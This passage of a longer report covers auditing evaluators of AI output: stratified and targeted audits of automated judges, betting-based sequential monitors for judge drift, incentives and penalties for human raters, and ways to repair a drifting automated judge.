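A random sample gives every verdict the same chance of an audit, including those nobody has reason to doubt. Substitutes that take less work can miss a problem entirely. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* simulated a break in the link between test scores and real outcomes. The simulated team still ran live experiments on changes with middling test scores, but a monitor that used only the experiments' results detected the break in 1.7% of runs.

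Random samples are poor at detecting a failure in one small category. Suppose refunds make up 5% of a company's traffic, and the judge's error rate on them jumps from 5% to 40% while staying at 5% elsewhere. The overall error rate rises only from 5% to 6.75%. A random audit of 200 verdicts would include only about 10 on refunds, and the expected number of errors in the whole sample would rise from 10 to 13.5, a difference that chance could easily produce.

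In a stratified audit, the company divides the verdicts into categories and samples each one. If it samples 40 refund verdicts and 160 others, the expected number of refund errors rises from 2 to 16. To estimate the overall error rate, it then has to weight each category's error rate by that category's share of traffic. With 16 errors in the 40 refund verdicts and 8 in the other 160, the weighted rate is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 5% = 6.75%. The unweighted rate, 24 errors in 200, would be 12%.

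In real audits, too, a good overall result can hide a weak category. *ATOD* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants that carry out tasks in conversation, reports a check of 2,880 decisions by an automated judge. Agreement was 94.0% overall, but only 81.6% on whether the assistant's unprompted suggestions were useful. That category had only 190 decisions, so even 50% agreement on it would have left the overall figure at about 92%, enough to pass the Safe RLHF rule. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), a judge passed a test across all 485 tasks, but on tasks about following precise instructions, its choices matched the dataset's preferred answer in only 58 of 154 calls.

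Splitting an audit into categories makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 categories and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is 64%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of categories, so each category needs stronger evidence to trigger an alarm.

### Targeted samples

If a judge reports how confident it is, auditing its least confident verdicts seems an obvious way to save labels. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, show how to do this without biasing the result. Applied to a judge, their estimate of the share of defective answers is:

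defect share = (1/n) × Σ [ f_i + (y_i − f_i) × a_i / π_i ]

Here f_i is the judge's verdict on answer i (1 for defective, 0 for good) and y_i is the reference label. a_i is 1 if the audit included the answer and 0 if not, and π_i is the probability that it was included. An error found in a group with a 10% chance of being audited counts ten times, because it stands for similar errors that the audit missed.

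Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts. It has low confidence in 200, of which 40 are wrong, and high confidence in the other 800, of which 4 are wrong. The company can get 200 reference labels. If it audits 60% of the low-confidence verdicts and 10% of the rest, it can estimate the number of defective answers to within about 15. Auditing 20% of all verdicts would use the same number of labels but give a margin of 26.

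But if the judge is overconfident and 80 of its high-confidence verdicts are wrong, the targeted audit has a margin of 54 and the uniform one a margin of 43. The targeted audit finds only a few of the errors among the high-confidence verdicts, and each counts ten times, so the estimate varies widely.

The ideal audit samples each kind of verdict in proportion to the judge's typical error on it. Nobody knows those errors in advance, and language models' confidence scores can be a poor guide to them because the models are often overconfident. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) reports that using poor confidence scores to target samples could be worse than sampling uniformly. Its method blends the two approaches, moving closer to uniform sampling when the scores are unreliable. In the paper's experiments, the blend was almost never worse than either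 approach alone. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) addresses the same sensitivity to poor scores by learning a smooth sampling rule from the data.

How much targeting helps in practice is uncertain. In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) reran Zrnic and Candès's experiment on survey data and found that uniform sampling gave slightly narrower confidence intervals than an even mix of uniform and targeted sampling. On three other datasets, the two methods performed about equally well. Their theory also supports a constant audit rate, but it covers only rules that set the rate without using information about the current item, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from good confidence scores.

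Targeting makes more sense when the aim is to correct verdicts rather than measure how many are wrong. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a human would agree with each of a judge's choices between two answers. It sends people the cases where this estimate is close to 50%, and also favours cases that are influential or unlike any already checked. It then uses the human labels to revise its estimates for similar cases, and reverses the judge's choice where disagreement seems more likely than not.

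With GPT-5.4 as the judge of 2,949 pairs of coding answers, AURA raised agreement with humans from 63.9% to 67.2% using about 101 human labels. Four standard methods with 590 labels each lowered agreement. Choosing which cases humans label accounts for only a minor part of AURA's advantage. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, targeted queries raised agreement by 3.33 percentage points and random queries raised it by 2.80. When the researchers didn't train the part of the system that learns which cases are similar, random queries raised agreement by 2.59 points and targeted queries by only 1.17.

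A company can use targeted audits to correct wrong verdicts and still audit a random sample to measure the error rate, much as the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed did.

### The trouble with testing every day

Most companies that audit an evaluator do so continually, so they have to decide when a run of errors justifies an alarm. Suppose a company audits some verdicts each day and runs an ordinary significance test on them every evening, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Even if the evaluator never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 evenings is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%.

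The company could instead pool all its audits so far and retest the growing total each evening. Successive tests then share data, so false alarms accumulate more slowly, but the chance of at least one still reaches about 25% after 20 evenings and keeps rising. An ordinary test limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% only if the company fixes the sample size in advance and tests once. Each further test adds another opportunity to raise one.

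### Testing by betting

A sequential test lets the company look after every audited verdict without losing the guarantee. One type imagines a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the claim that the evaluator is working properly. Suppose the claim is that at most 5% of its verdicts are wrong. After each audited verdict, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by:

1 + λ(x − 0.05)

Here x is 1 if the verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right, and λ is the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing the result. With λ = 2, each correct verdict multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.9 and each error multiplies it by 2.9. If exactly 5% of verdicts are wrong, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 2.9 = 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. If fewer are wrong, the gambler tends to lose.

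The company raises an alarm when the gambler's wealth reaches 20 units, which keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%. If the gambler stops playing on reaching 20 units, and has probability P of getting there, the expected wealth is at least 20 × P. Bets that gain nothing on average can't raise the expected wealth above the initial 1 unit, whatever the rule for stopping, so P can't exceed 1/20.

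This result is Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) reports that Ville called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin, because a gambler has little chance of bankrupting the casino. The 5% limit applies for as long as the monitor runs, no matter how often anyone checks it or why they stop.

Here is a run in which the 5th, 12th, 14th, 21st and 27th audited verdicts are wrong:

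| Verdicts audited | Errors so far | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.90 |
| 11 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 14 | 3 | 7.65 |
| 20 | 3 | 4.07 |
| 21 | 4 | 11.80 |
| 26 | 4 | 6.97 |
| 27 | 5 | 20.20 |

The alarm sounds at the 27th verdict. If the evaluator's true error rate has risen to 15%, wealth grows by about 7% per audited verdict on average, so an alarm typically takes about 43 audits. Reducing the chance of a false alarm from 5% to 1% means raising the threshold from 20 to 100, and reaching the higher threshold takes about 23 more audits.

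The size of the bet affects the speed of detection but not the guarantee. At a true error rate of 10%, detection would take around 260 audits with λ = 2 and about 145 with λ = 1. A gambler can therefore start cautiously and adjust λ to past results, as long as each bet is placed before the result it applies to. Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas extended the method in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) to averages of any scores with fixed limits, such as a judge's marks between 0 and 1.

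After a long period with few errors, a simple monitor can be slow to detect a rise. After 100 verdicts with 5 errors, the gambler in the example would have less than 0.01 left and would need about 110 audits to detect a rise to 15%. One solution is to hold back part of the initial money for bets that start later, so that earlier losses never use it all up. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* uses such a mixture of bets, but notes that its guarantee assumes known parameters, which a real team would have to estimate.

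### Has the product changed, or the judge?

The tests so far assume that someone supplies correct reference labels. Human labels are too slow and expensive for constant monitoring, so a company may use a strong automated judge as the reference for a cheaper one. If the scores the strong judge gives fall, the company's product may have become worse, or the judge's provider may have changed the judge. If the company mistakes one for the other, it could withdraw a product that hasn't declined or ignore a real decline.

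*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a monitor that separates the two. A cheap judge scores every answer, and a strong judge also scores a random 30%. For the remaining answers, the monitor uses the cheap judge's scores, corrected using the answers both judges scored. For each combination of topic and criterion, a betting process tests whether the strong judge's average score has fallen more than 0.05 below its healthy level, on a scale from 0 to 1.

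The second part is an anchor set of 200 items with fixed human labels. After every five answers, the current strong judge rescores one anchor chosen at random. Li converts the difference between the judge's score y and the human label h into a gap between 0 and 1:

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

Another betting process compares g with q, its average at the start. To detect a harsher judge, the process multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ(q − g). A companion process uses the opposite sign to detect a more lenient judge. Suppose q is 0.5, meaning that the judge originally matched the human labels on average. If the judge now scores an anchor 0.25 below its label, g is 0.375. With the largest permitted bet, λ = 2, the first process's wealth grows by a factor of 1.25.

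The main experiment had ten anchor processes, one for each combination of five criteria and two directions. Li allowed them a combined false-alarm rate of 10%, or 1% each, so each had a threshold of 100. Twenty-one results like the one above would reach it, after about 105 live answers. The main monitor split the same 10% allowance across 30 combinations of topic and criterion, so its threshold was 300.

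A change in the product can't affect the anchors, because they contain none of its new answers. Only a change in the judge can shift their scores, apart from chance. Li turns this into a rule with a waiting period, the guard window, of W answers:

| What happens | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Neither alarm sounds | No change detected |
| The main alarm sounds, and no anchor alarm comes before it or within W answers after it | The product has changed |
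| The anchor alarm sounds without a main alarm, before it, or within W answers after it | The judge has changed |

If both the product and the judge have changed, the correct output under this rule is "judge". Li chose this because a changed judge makes the main alarm untrustworthy, but a real decline in the product can then go unconfirmed until someone has dealt with the judge.

### The race between the alarms

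A harsher judge also lowers the scores of live answers, so it can set off the main alarm as well. If the main alarm sounds more than W answers before the anchor alarm, the monitor blames the product by mistake. The probability of this error is:

P( main alarm time + W < anchor alarm time )

Rescoring anchors more often and using a longer guard window both make the error less likely. Having the strong judge score more live answers makes the error more likely, because the main alarm then reacts sooner when the judge's scoring changes. A company that scores more live answers without also rescoring anchors more often can therefore get more wrong diagnoses.

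Li tested the monitor on assistants' answers from HelpSteer2 and summaries from TL;DR, both public datasets. Each simulated run had 1,200 answers, and any change took effect at answer 300. In one test, a different Gemini model replaced the strong judge and was slightly more lenient, raising scores by up to 0.07. In another, the same judge received a stricter prompt, which lowered its scores by up to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and 0.23 on TL;DR.

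| Test | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| New judge version detected | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |
| Typical delay | 498 answers | 555 answers |
| Strict prompt attributed to the judge, W = 50 | 91 of 120 runs | 115 of 120 runs |
| The same, W = 150 | 102 of 120 runs | 119 of 120 runs |
| The same, W = 300 | 110 of 120 runs | 120 of 120 runs |
| Typical delay | 370 answers | 205 answers |

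In half of the 120 runs with the strict prompt, the product also became worse. The monitor never attributed the new judge version's effect to the product, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The main monitor detects only falling scores, and a more lenient judge raises them, so the strict prompt is the real test of attribution. The larger change on TL;DR was easier to attribute because the anchor alarm went off sooner.

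The method was unreliable with too few anchors. Li repeated the test with an artificial drop of 0.25 in the judge's scores, a guard window of 50, and only 50 anchors, rescored once every 20 answers. In the 60 HelpSteer2 runs where only the judge had changed, the monitor detected a change every time but wrongly attributed it to the product in 48. With 200 anchors, rescored every five answers, it attributed the change to the judge in all 60. With the smaller anchor set, the monitor also detected the new judge version in only 4 of 60 runs on either dataset.

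Li compared the anchor alarm with a common industry practice, which tests recent anchor scores for a shift at the 5% level after every new observation. On HelpSteer2, this repeated testing raised a false alarm in 75% of runs without a change, compared with 3% for the betting test. In 16 of 60 runs with a change, it raised an alarm before the change happened. Page–Hinkley, an older method for detecting changes, had a false-alarm rate of 8% after calibration, but it detected the new judge version in only 8% of runs.

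### Detection, cost and the age of the anchors

The monitor was less reliable at detecting a decline in the product. When only the product changed, it detected the decline in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR. In most of the failures, it raised no alarm. For some combinations of topic and criterion on HelpSteer2, it never detected the decline.

The monitor still needed a separate process for each topic. When Li pooled the topics, it never detected a mild decline confined to one of them, whether the strong judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of answers. With separate processes, it detected the decline in half of the runs when the judge scored 20% of answers and in nearly three-quarters when the judge scored 30%.

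Li also tried having the strong judge score more answers on a topic as evidence of a problem there built up. This detected the mild decline in about as many cases as a fixed 20% sample did. It cost 28% as much as scoring every answer with the strong judge, compared with 33% for the fixed sample. Targeting answers whose cheap score was close to the healthy level detected the decline in every run, but it cost almost 90% as much as scoring every answer, because many healthy answers also scored close to that level.

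The full monitor, with anchors, costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything (about $10 instead of $15.60 per 10,000 answers at Li's prices), and up to 71% as much with a guard window of 300 on HelpSteer2. A version that costs 21% as much misses most declines in the product. These figures exclude the human labels for the anchors, which could easily cost more than the judge calls. For a planned change of judge, the 200-call audit before the switch is a more direct check. Li's monitor is most useful when a provider changes the judge without notice.

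Li's anchor alarm pools all topics, so it can miss a judge that has changed on only one, such as refunds. The method also depends on the human labels staying valid. If the company changes its refund rule and updates the judge's prompt, the judge may correctly disagree with the labels that experts gave the anchors under the old rule. The alarm would then detect a real change in the judge, but the error would be in the outdated labels. Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically but doesn't say how often.

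## Consequences for human raters: pay, feedback and removal

An audit can show that a rater's verdicts have become less accurate, but the rater may carry on as before. Major League Baseball had this problem when it began monitoring its umpires. From 2001, cameras in some ballparks tracked every pitch, and the league sent umpires discs comparing the recordings with their calls. *Umpire Analytics* (Mills, 2017) recounts that some umpires never received the discs, and that the league could do little about those who ignored them, such as Jerry Crawford, who threw his in the bin.

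Raters who earn money by the item have a further reason to ignore a check, because careful work takes time.

### What a failed check has to cost

Suppose guessing saves a rater $0.20 worth of time per item, which is 48 seconds at $15 an hour. Gold items make up 5% of the work, and a guess fails half of them. Each guess then carries a 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% chance of a failed check, so careful work pays only if:

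0.025 × cost of a failure > $0.20

A failure therefore has to cost the rater more than $8, about half an hour's pay. If the company only withholds payment for the failed item, guessing is more profitable.

Careful raters fail some gold items too, which raises the break-even cost. If they fail 5%, guessing adds only 45 percentage points to the failure rate, and the cost becomes 0.20 / (0.05 × 0.45) = $8.89. At that cost, even a careful rater who judges 1,000 items would meet 50 gold items, fail two or three and lose about $22.

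The share of gold items that are defective matters more. A rater who passes everything unread fails only on the defective ones, so if these are a tenth of the gold items, the penalty per failure has to be $40 to deter this rater. Recognisable gold items also weaken the incentive. A rater who can spot half of them, and takes care only over those, runs half the risk of failing, so the penalty has to rise from the original $8 to $16. If the rater can spot them all, no penalty is high enough to deter carelessness on the other items.

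A company can use the risk of removal instead of an $8 fine. If losing the job would cost a rater $400, a 2% chance of removal for each failed gold item has the same expected cost. The calculation also assumes that raters care only about money. Raters who take pride in their work need less pressure, or none.

### A bonus for passing

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* models the problem as a contract between a company and a rater whose effort the company can't see. In one version, the rater judges a share θ of the items carefully and flips a coin for the rest. The company moves first. It offers a base payment, plus a bonus if the effort it estimates from n gold items passes a test. The rater then chooses the effort that maximises:

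G(pay) − E(θ)

G is the value of the pay to the rater, and each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The rater therefore dislikes risk, and the company has to offer more to offset the chance of missing the bonus through bad luck. E is the burden of effort on the rater, which rises faster as the rater approaches full effort. If raters didn't mind risk, a single gold item with a large enough stake would be enough.

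For a rater whose effort stays fixed at a level comfortably above the pass mark, the chance of failing through bad luck falls exponentially as the number of gold items, n, grows. But a strategic rater sees that the test has become more precise and that a smaller safety margin is enough.

A simplified case shows how much this matters. Let the company's estimate follow a bell curve centred on the rater's true effort, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. If the pass mark is τ, the rater clears it by z = √n × (θ − τ) standard deviations. The rater adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it adds to the expected bonus:

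W × √n × φ(z) = E′(θ)

Here W is the value of the bonus to the rater, φ is the height of the bell curve, and E′ is the cost of a little more effort. When n grows, φ(z) has to shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The bell curve drops so steeply that z only has to rise to roughly √(log n) for this. The chance of missing the bonus is about φ(z)/z, which is of order:

1/√(n log n)

Suppose a rater misses the bonus 10% of the time with 25 gold items. With 100 gold items and the same effort, the rater would miss it 0.5% of the time, but a strategic rater cuts the safety margin by about a third and misses it 4% of the time. The company can raise the pass mark to restore the effort it wants, but the rater will stay close to the new mark. The paper proves that, in the worst case, no test for awarding the bonus can beat this rate while keeping effort at the desired level.

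Paying a small amount for each correct gold item avoids the sudden drop in pay just below the pass mark. The company's loss from not seeing the rater's effort is then inversely proportional to the number of gold items, so quadrupling them cuts the loss to a quarter, whereas under the bonus it would fall to about 40%. But payment per item gives the company less control than a pass mark, which keeps effort close to a chosen standard.

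In the Prolific experiment that compared gold items with instructed questions, each person judged which of two answers was safer in nine pairs. Two of the pairs were checks, and people could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both right. Both groups had the same two check pairs, but the instructed version named the answer to select.

| Type of check | Accuracy on ordinary items, both checks right | Accuracy on ordinary items, at least one wrong | Gap |
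|---|---|---|---|
| Gold items | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed questions | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The paper suggests that the wider gap with gold items may reflect a stronger influence on raters' behaviour. But each person judged only seven ordinary items, and nobody worked without a bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

### Matching the consequence to the cause

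The right response to a failed gold item depends on why the rater failed it. The failure itself doesn't show the cause, but the pattern of errors often gives a clue.

| Cause | Typical pattern | Suitable consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | The rater gets one rule wrong repeatedly and is otherwise accurate | Feedback, then retraining if the error persists |
| Missing expertise | Errors cluster in one subject | Reassignment to other work |
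| Carelessness | Errors on easy items of every kind, often after very fast work | A warning, then a lost bonus |
| Fraud | An AI model did the work, or the rater chose bad answers on purpose | Removal, and a recheck of earlier verdicts |
| Honest disagreement | Errors on items that divide careful raters, with a reason the rater can explain | No penalty; an expert settles the case and may revise the criteria |

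Raters who have misread a rule need the rule explained, which a fine doesn't do. Feedback won't stop a rater who is cheating. When a rater is removed, the verdicts they have already given stay in the reward model's training data unless someone takes them out.

An accurate rater can also fail a check through bad luck. Suppose a company removes anyone who gets fewer than 45 of 50 gold items right. A rater with a true accuracy of 95% has about a 4% chance of falling short. If the company applies the rule every month with fresh items, that rater's chance of removal within a year is 37%. Testing an evaluator every evening raises the risk of a false alarm in the same way, but here a false alarm means somebody loses their job. A sequential test would limit the risk, as would a second, larger check before any removal.

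### Whether feedback works

One early attempt to measure the effect of feedback failed. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, followed raters scoring an essay for the Golden State Examination. They estimated each rater's severity in five successive periods and reported the results to "table leaders", who interpreted them for the raters. The raters drifted towards the average severity, but the planned comparison with a control condition didn't work. The researchers attributed this to contamination at the level of the table leaders. The drift may therefore have had nothing to do with the feedback.

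Later experiments kept the groups apart more successfully. Huang and Chen (2022), in *Individualized feedback to raters in language assessment*, randomly assigned 93 people with no rating experience to receive individual feedback once, twice or not at all. Feedback significantly reduced differences in how severely raters scored, and their scores fitted the statistical model better. *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy* describes two experiments by the testing organisation ETS. Newly trained raters who received immediate feedback on about a quarter of the responses they scored became more accurate than raters who received none. A structured form listing a response's strengths and weaknesses worked at least as well as a written explanation of the correct score.

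*Rater training*, a controlled study of training for people who rate performance, found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy and that feedback on those ratings improved it further. In *Effects of Rater Training on the Assessment of L2 English Oral Proficiency*, 11 teachers ranked pupils' spoken English more consistently after training but differed more in severity. The study had no control group, so training may not have caused either change.

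These studies mostly concern new raters, who have the most to learn. Experienced professionals may respond less. *Methods used to design audit and feedback interventions to change clinical practice* reports that when health services audit clinicians and give them the results, compliance with the desired practice typically rises by only 2.7%, with a middle range of 0 to 8.6%. But feedback seems to have few side effects. *Reconsidering performance management to support innovative changes in health care services* cites a review of 140 trials in which feedback changed behaviour without financial incentives and almost nobody reported harmful consequences. Studies of financial incentives report harmful consequences much more often.

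### Umpires with and without useful feedback

Baseball has a longer record, with a camera as the reference. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire decides whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, an imaginary box over home plate. If it did, it is a "strike", and otherwise it is a "ball".

In 2009 the league replaced the discs with detailed online reports after every game. Mills found that umpires' accuracy rose from 85.35% in 2008 to 89.0% in 2014. By 2015, umpires correctly called 87.8% of true strikes, up from about 78.7%, and 90.7% of true balls, up from 88.4%. If a called strike counts as a detection, their net detection rate rose from 0.67 to 0.79.

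In *Technological innovations in monitoring and evaluation* (2017), Mills reports that the timing of Major League Baseball umpires' gains in accuracy fits the introduction of monitoring and then of better training and feedback. This suggests that the changes helped, but every umpire got the new reports, so there is no untreated group for comparison. The umpires had little obvious incentive to improve. Postseason assignments were supposed to reward merit but were largely unrelated to accuracy. Mills suggests that professional pride or simply being watched may have been enough. Newer umpires improved most, however, and many of them were competing for permanent contracts, which may explain their larger gains, though they may also have better eyesight.

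A later change shows how much the scoring method can affect evaluators' decisions. Until 2025, the league forgave umpires for wrong calls within two inches of the zone's edge. A new labour agreement cut this margin to 0.75 inches. According to Sports Illustrated, the league had not told umpires to call a smaller zone, but FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* reports that they called more balls after the change. Overall accuracy reached a record 92.83%, while accuracy on pitches inside the zone fell by 1.7 percentage points.

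Both can happen at once because 68% of the calls concern pitches outside the zone, so a gain of 0.8 percentage points there offsets a loss of 1.7 points inside it. The same effect is worse for a company that rewards raters for overall accuracy. If 90% of answers are good, a rater who starts passing more doubtful answers can gain 1 point of accuracy on the good answers, lose 9 points on the defective ones and keep the same score. Scoring accuracy on good and defective answers separately removes this incentive.

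### Contractors removed for using AI

A contractor on OpenAI's projects told Cox, who reported the firings for 404 Media in September 2026, that letting AI do the work is practically the only offence that leads to immediate removal. The contractor said "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, says it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

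The offence is serious because it defeats the purpose of hiring a person. A company that thinks it is collecting human judgments instead gets verdicts from an automated judge it did not choose or test. If the company then uses those verdicts to check another automated judge, it is only comparing one model with another.

The ban on AI also applies to reviewers and covers even Grammarly and machine translation. According to their instructions, detection tools such as GPTZero are unreliable. Reviewers look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work, and must judge the overall pattern instead of relying on a single clue. They don't reveal why they suspect someone, because people who know the signs can hide them more easily. Contractors also post examples in Slack channels and ask each other whether they are looking at AI, and one said the answer is usually yes.

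How often reviewers accuse innocent people is unknown, but even a low error rate would matter at this scale. Suppose 500 of 10,000 contractors use AI. If reviewers catch 80% of them and wrongly suspect 2% of the others, they will suspect 400 people who used AI and 190 who didn't, so almost a third of the suspects will be innocent. Mercor's promise to act only on confirmed cases would protect the innocent ones if confirmation involves new evidence, but not if a second reviewer only looks at the same evidence, such as em dashes.

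At least one removal was justified under the rules. The contractor admitted to Cox that they had used AI for "a little boost", and said the work gave them no joy or sense of contributing to society. Their termination letter cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Removing them protected the project from their future verdicts, but it wouldn't make the work less dull for their replacement.

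### Unclear metrics and short time limits

An incentive works only if raters know what earns the reward. In the bonus model, the rater knows the test and works out how much effort it takes to pass. Many real raters don't have this information. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union and a campaign group, surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Only 14% said their employer had made the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. The organisers found respondents through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with complaints. Still, 14% is low enough that the problem is unlikely to be confined to a few projects.

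Some workers never learned why a reviewer had rejected their work. "How can you improve if you don't know that?" one asked. Another described a target of 97% accuracy, based on guidelines that didn't cover the range of AI answers they had to rate. Only 13% of respondents said they were never given tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. Penalising raters who fail under these conditions doesn't fix the criteria or the training, which may be the cause.

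Time limits can also reward careless work. More than half of the respondents who had to meet average task times said the times were often too short for accurate work. A rater at the contractor Telus described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that might last three hours, and said anyone who took ten minutes would be paid for five.

At $15 an hour, the median wage in the survey, rushing to avoid those five unpaid minutes saves the rater $1.25, compared with $0.20 in the earlier example. If raters who rush fail half of the gold items, as they would by guessing, each failure now has to cost them more than $50 before careful work leaves them better off. The company could raise the penalty to match, but paying for the time that careful work takes would be simpler.

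Google used to encourage raters to pass an item on to someone else if they lacked the expertise to rate it. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood instead. Letting raters decline an item takes time, but it prevents some errors that penalizing raters later can't undo.

### Dissent, secrecy and appeals

Penalties can teach raters to conform. Suppose a company pays a bonus for matching the majority, and a rater notices a subtle error that seven out of ten colleagues would miss. Reporting the error will probably lose the rater the bonus, which is a reason to keep quiet. Agreement among raters then rises because they have learned to predict one another.

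Companies can reduce this danger by tying pay to accuracy only on items with nearly certain answers, and by judging raters against expert labels instead of a majority vote. Raters who disagree on harder items can explain their reasons, and the company can give them feedback without changing their pay. If the raters are there to express their own views, as in Coyne's authority model, their disagreement isn't an error. Under this scheme, though, nobody earns a bonus for careful work on the hardest items, where care may matter most.

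Higher stakes also give raters more reason to learn which items are gold and tell colleagues. One remedy is to audit ordinary items chosen at random after the rater has submitted them, so the rater can't recognise the checks while working. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* allows for this kind of sample as well as gold items prepared in advance. Random audits cost more because someone has to judge each sampled item afresh.

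Secrecy about the reasons for suspensions is harder to resolve. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's task marketplace MTurk, accepts that platforms withhold their reasons to stop scammers, but objects that "you don't punish the good people to punish the bad people". In the survey, 31% of workers had experienced a suspension, and 88% of those went unpaid during it. A former Outlier worker was suspended for three months after what looked like an automated flag. Support sent what seemed to be a template reply, and the worker returned only because a friendly manager intervened. Another Outlier worker, a business specialist, had to appeal after a non-specialist marked their work down. Managers often advised people in this position to raise their average with more good work instead of appealing.

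Keeping the signs of fraud secret protects the audit, but that is a poor reason to hide ordinary mistakes from raters, because the feedback that helped raters in the ETS experiments told them what was right or wrong with a response. A company can show a rater the failed item, the correct verdict and the relevant rule, then retire that item. It will have to make more gold items, but raters will have a chance to improve. If the company suspects fraud, it can tell the rater what the accusation is and which work is in dispute without revealing how it detected the problem. A reviewer who hasn't seen the first reviewer's conclusion can then decide the appeal, and a rater who wins should receive back pay.

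Companies worried that everyone will appeal could limit the number of appeals, as baseball does. In 2025, teams in Triple-A, the highest minor league, could challenge a limited number of calls and have a tracking system decide. FanGraphs reports about four challenges a game, half of them successful. Players were good at finding the mistakes. Umpires in that league got about 93% of calls right overall, so the challenged calls were wrong roughly seven times as often as the average call.

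Raters limited to a few appeals a month would have a similar reason to choose carefully which decisions to appeal. Some appeals would reveal errors in the gold items, which the company could correct before they counted against another rater.

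## Keeping an automated judge accurate in service

Pay and the threat of removal have no effect on an automated judge. When an audit shows that its verdicts have become less accurate, a company can change the judge's prompt, retrain it, switch to another version or limit what its verdicts decide, depending on the fault.

### Choosing a repair

Engineers first need to know whether the judge has changed, which they can check by rescoring a fixed anchor set, as in Li's monitor. They can then choose from five repairs, which they often combine.

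| Repair | When it fits | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate: convert the scores or correct the reported rate | The scores have shifted by a similar amount everywhere | The judge ranks answers differently, or gives nearly all of them the same score |
| Re-tune: rewrite the prompt or retrain the weights | The judge misapplies a rule or handles a new kind of answer badly | The criteria or the reference labels are wrong |
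| Roll back to an earlier version | The errors began when someone changed the model or the prompt | The rules have changed since, or the old version is gone |
| Withhold: stop acting on the verdicts | The judge no longer separates good answers from bad, or nobody knows the cause yet | Nobody else can do the judging |
| Judge past items again | Somebody has already relied on faulty verdicts | The company did not keep the answers |

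Recalibration is the easiest repair, but it leaves many individual errors in place. In Sunkavalli's study of Portuguese essays, one judge scored about 148 points too low on a 1,000-point scale. With a pass mark of 600, it wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. Sunkavalli then estimated the judge's average error from 100 essays with human scores and added it to the judge's scores. Wrongful fails dropped to 10%, but wrongful passes rose to 16%, so the judge still misclassified about a quarter of the essays. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the 12 judges should make pass/fail decisions unassisted.

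More human scores would not have helped much. Ten human-scored essays reduced the typical error across the 12 judges from 191 points to 167, and a hundred reduced it to 160.

A correction to a reported rate can also overshoot if the judge's error rates were measured on different material. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied the correction that Lee and colleagues describe to subsets of a benchmark, using error rates measured on the whole benchmark. The subsets were easier, and 30 of the 35 corrected accuracy figures came out above 100%. Those figures were obviously wrong, but an overshoot from 80% to 90% would have looked plausible.

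Re-tuning usually means editing the prompt, because that takes minutes and works with any model. Retraining the weights takes more labels and a model the company can train. A judge retrained on newer answers can often still grade older ones. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025), judges trained on answers from newer, stronger models graded older answers about as well as judges trained on those older answers, though less accurately than they graded newer ones.

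Swapping in another model has less predictable results. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, a different model performed best on each of three datasets, so a team has to test candidates on its own material.

A rollback works only if the old version is still available. The judge that became unavailable during Sunkavalli's study worked normally until its provider classed it as "legacy", after which it scored none of the 12 test essays. Teams that rent a judge therefore can't count on a rollback unless they have a tested substitute. A rollback can also bring back old mistakes. If a team updated the judge's prompt because the refund rule changed, going back to the previous prompt restores the outdated rule.

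A company can withhold a judge without switching it off. It can let the judge keep grading while people make the decisions, withdraw it only from refunds, or restrict it to the part of the job it still does well. For example, the Mistral version whose scores had collapsed in the study by Zhang and Yang could still list a proposal's defects. Withholding a judge is harder when it acts as a gate, because either people must check the answers in its place, which limits how many can go out, or customers receive unchecked ones.

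### Correcting past verdicts

Repairing the judge does not correct the verdicts it has already given. Testing laboratories have long had rules for this situation. Training slides from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, quote those in the laboratory standard ISO/IEC 17025. A laboratory that finds faulty work must decide, based on the risk, whether to stop or repeat the work and withhold reports. It must also analyse the effect on earlier results.

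A company that runs a judge can do the same only if it has kept enough information.

| What to keep | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The question and the full answer | Judging the item again |
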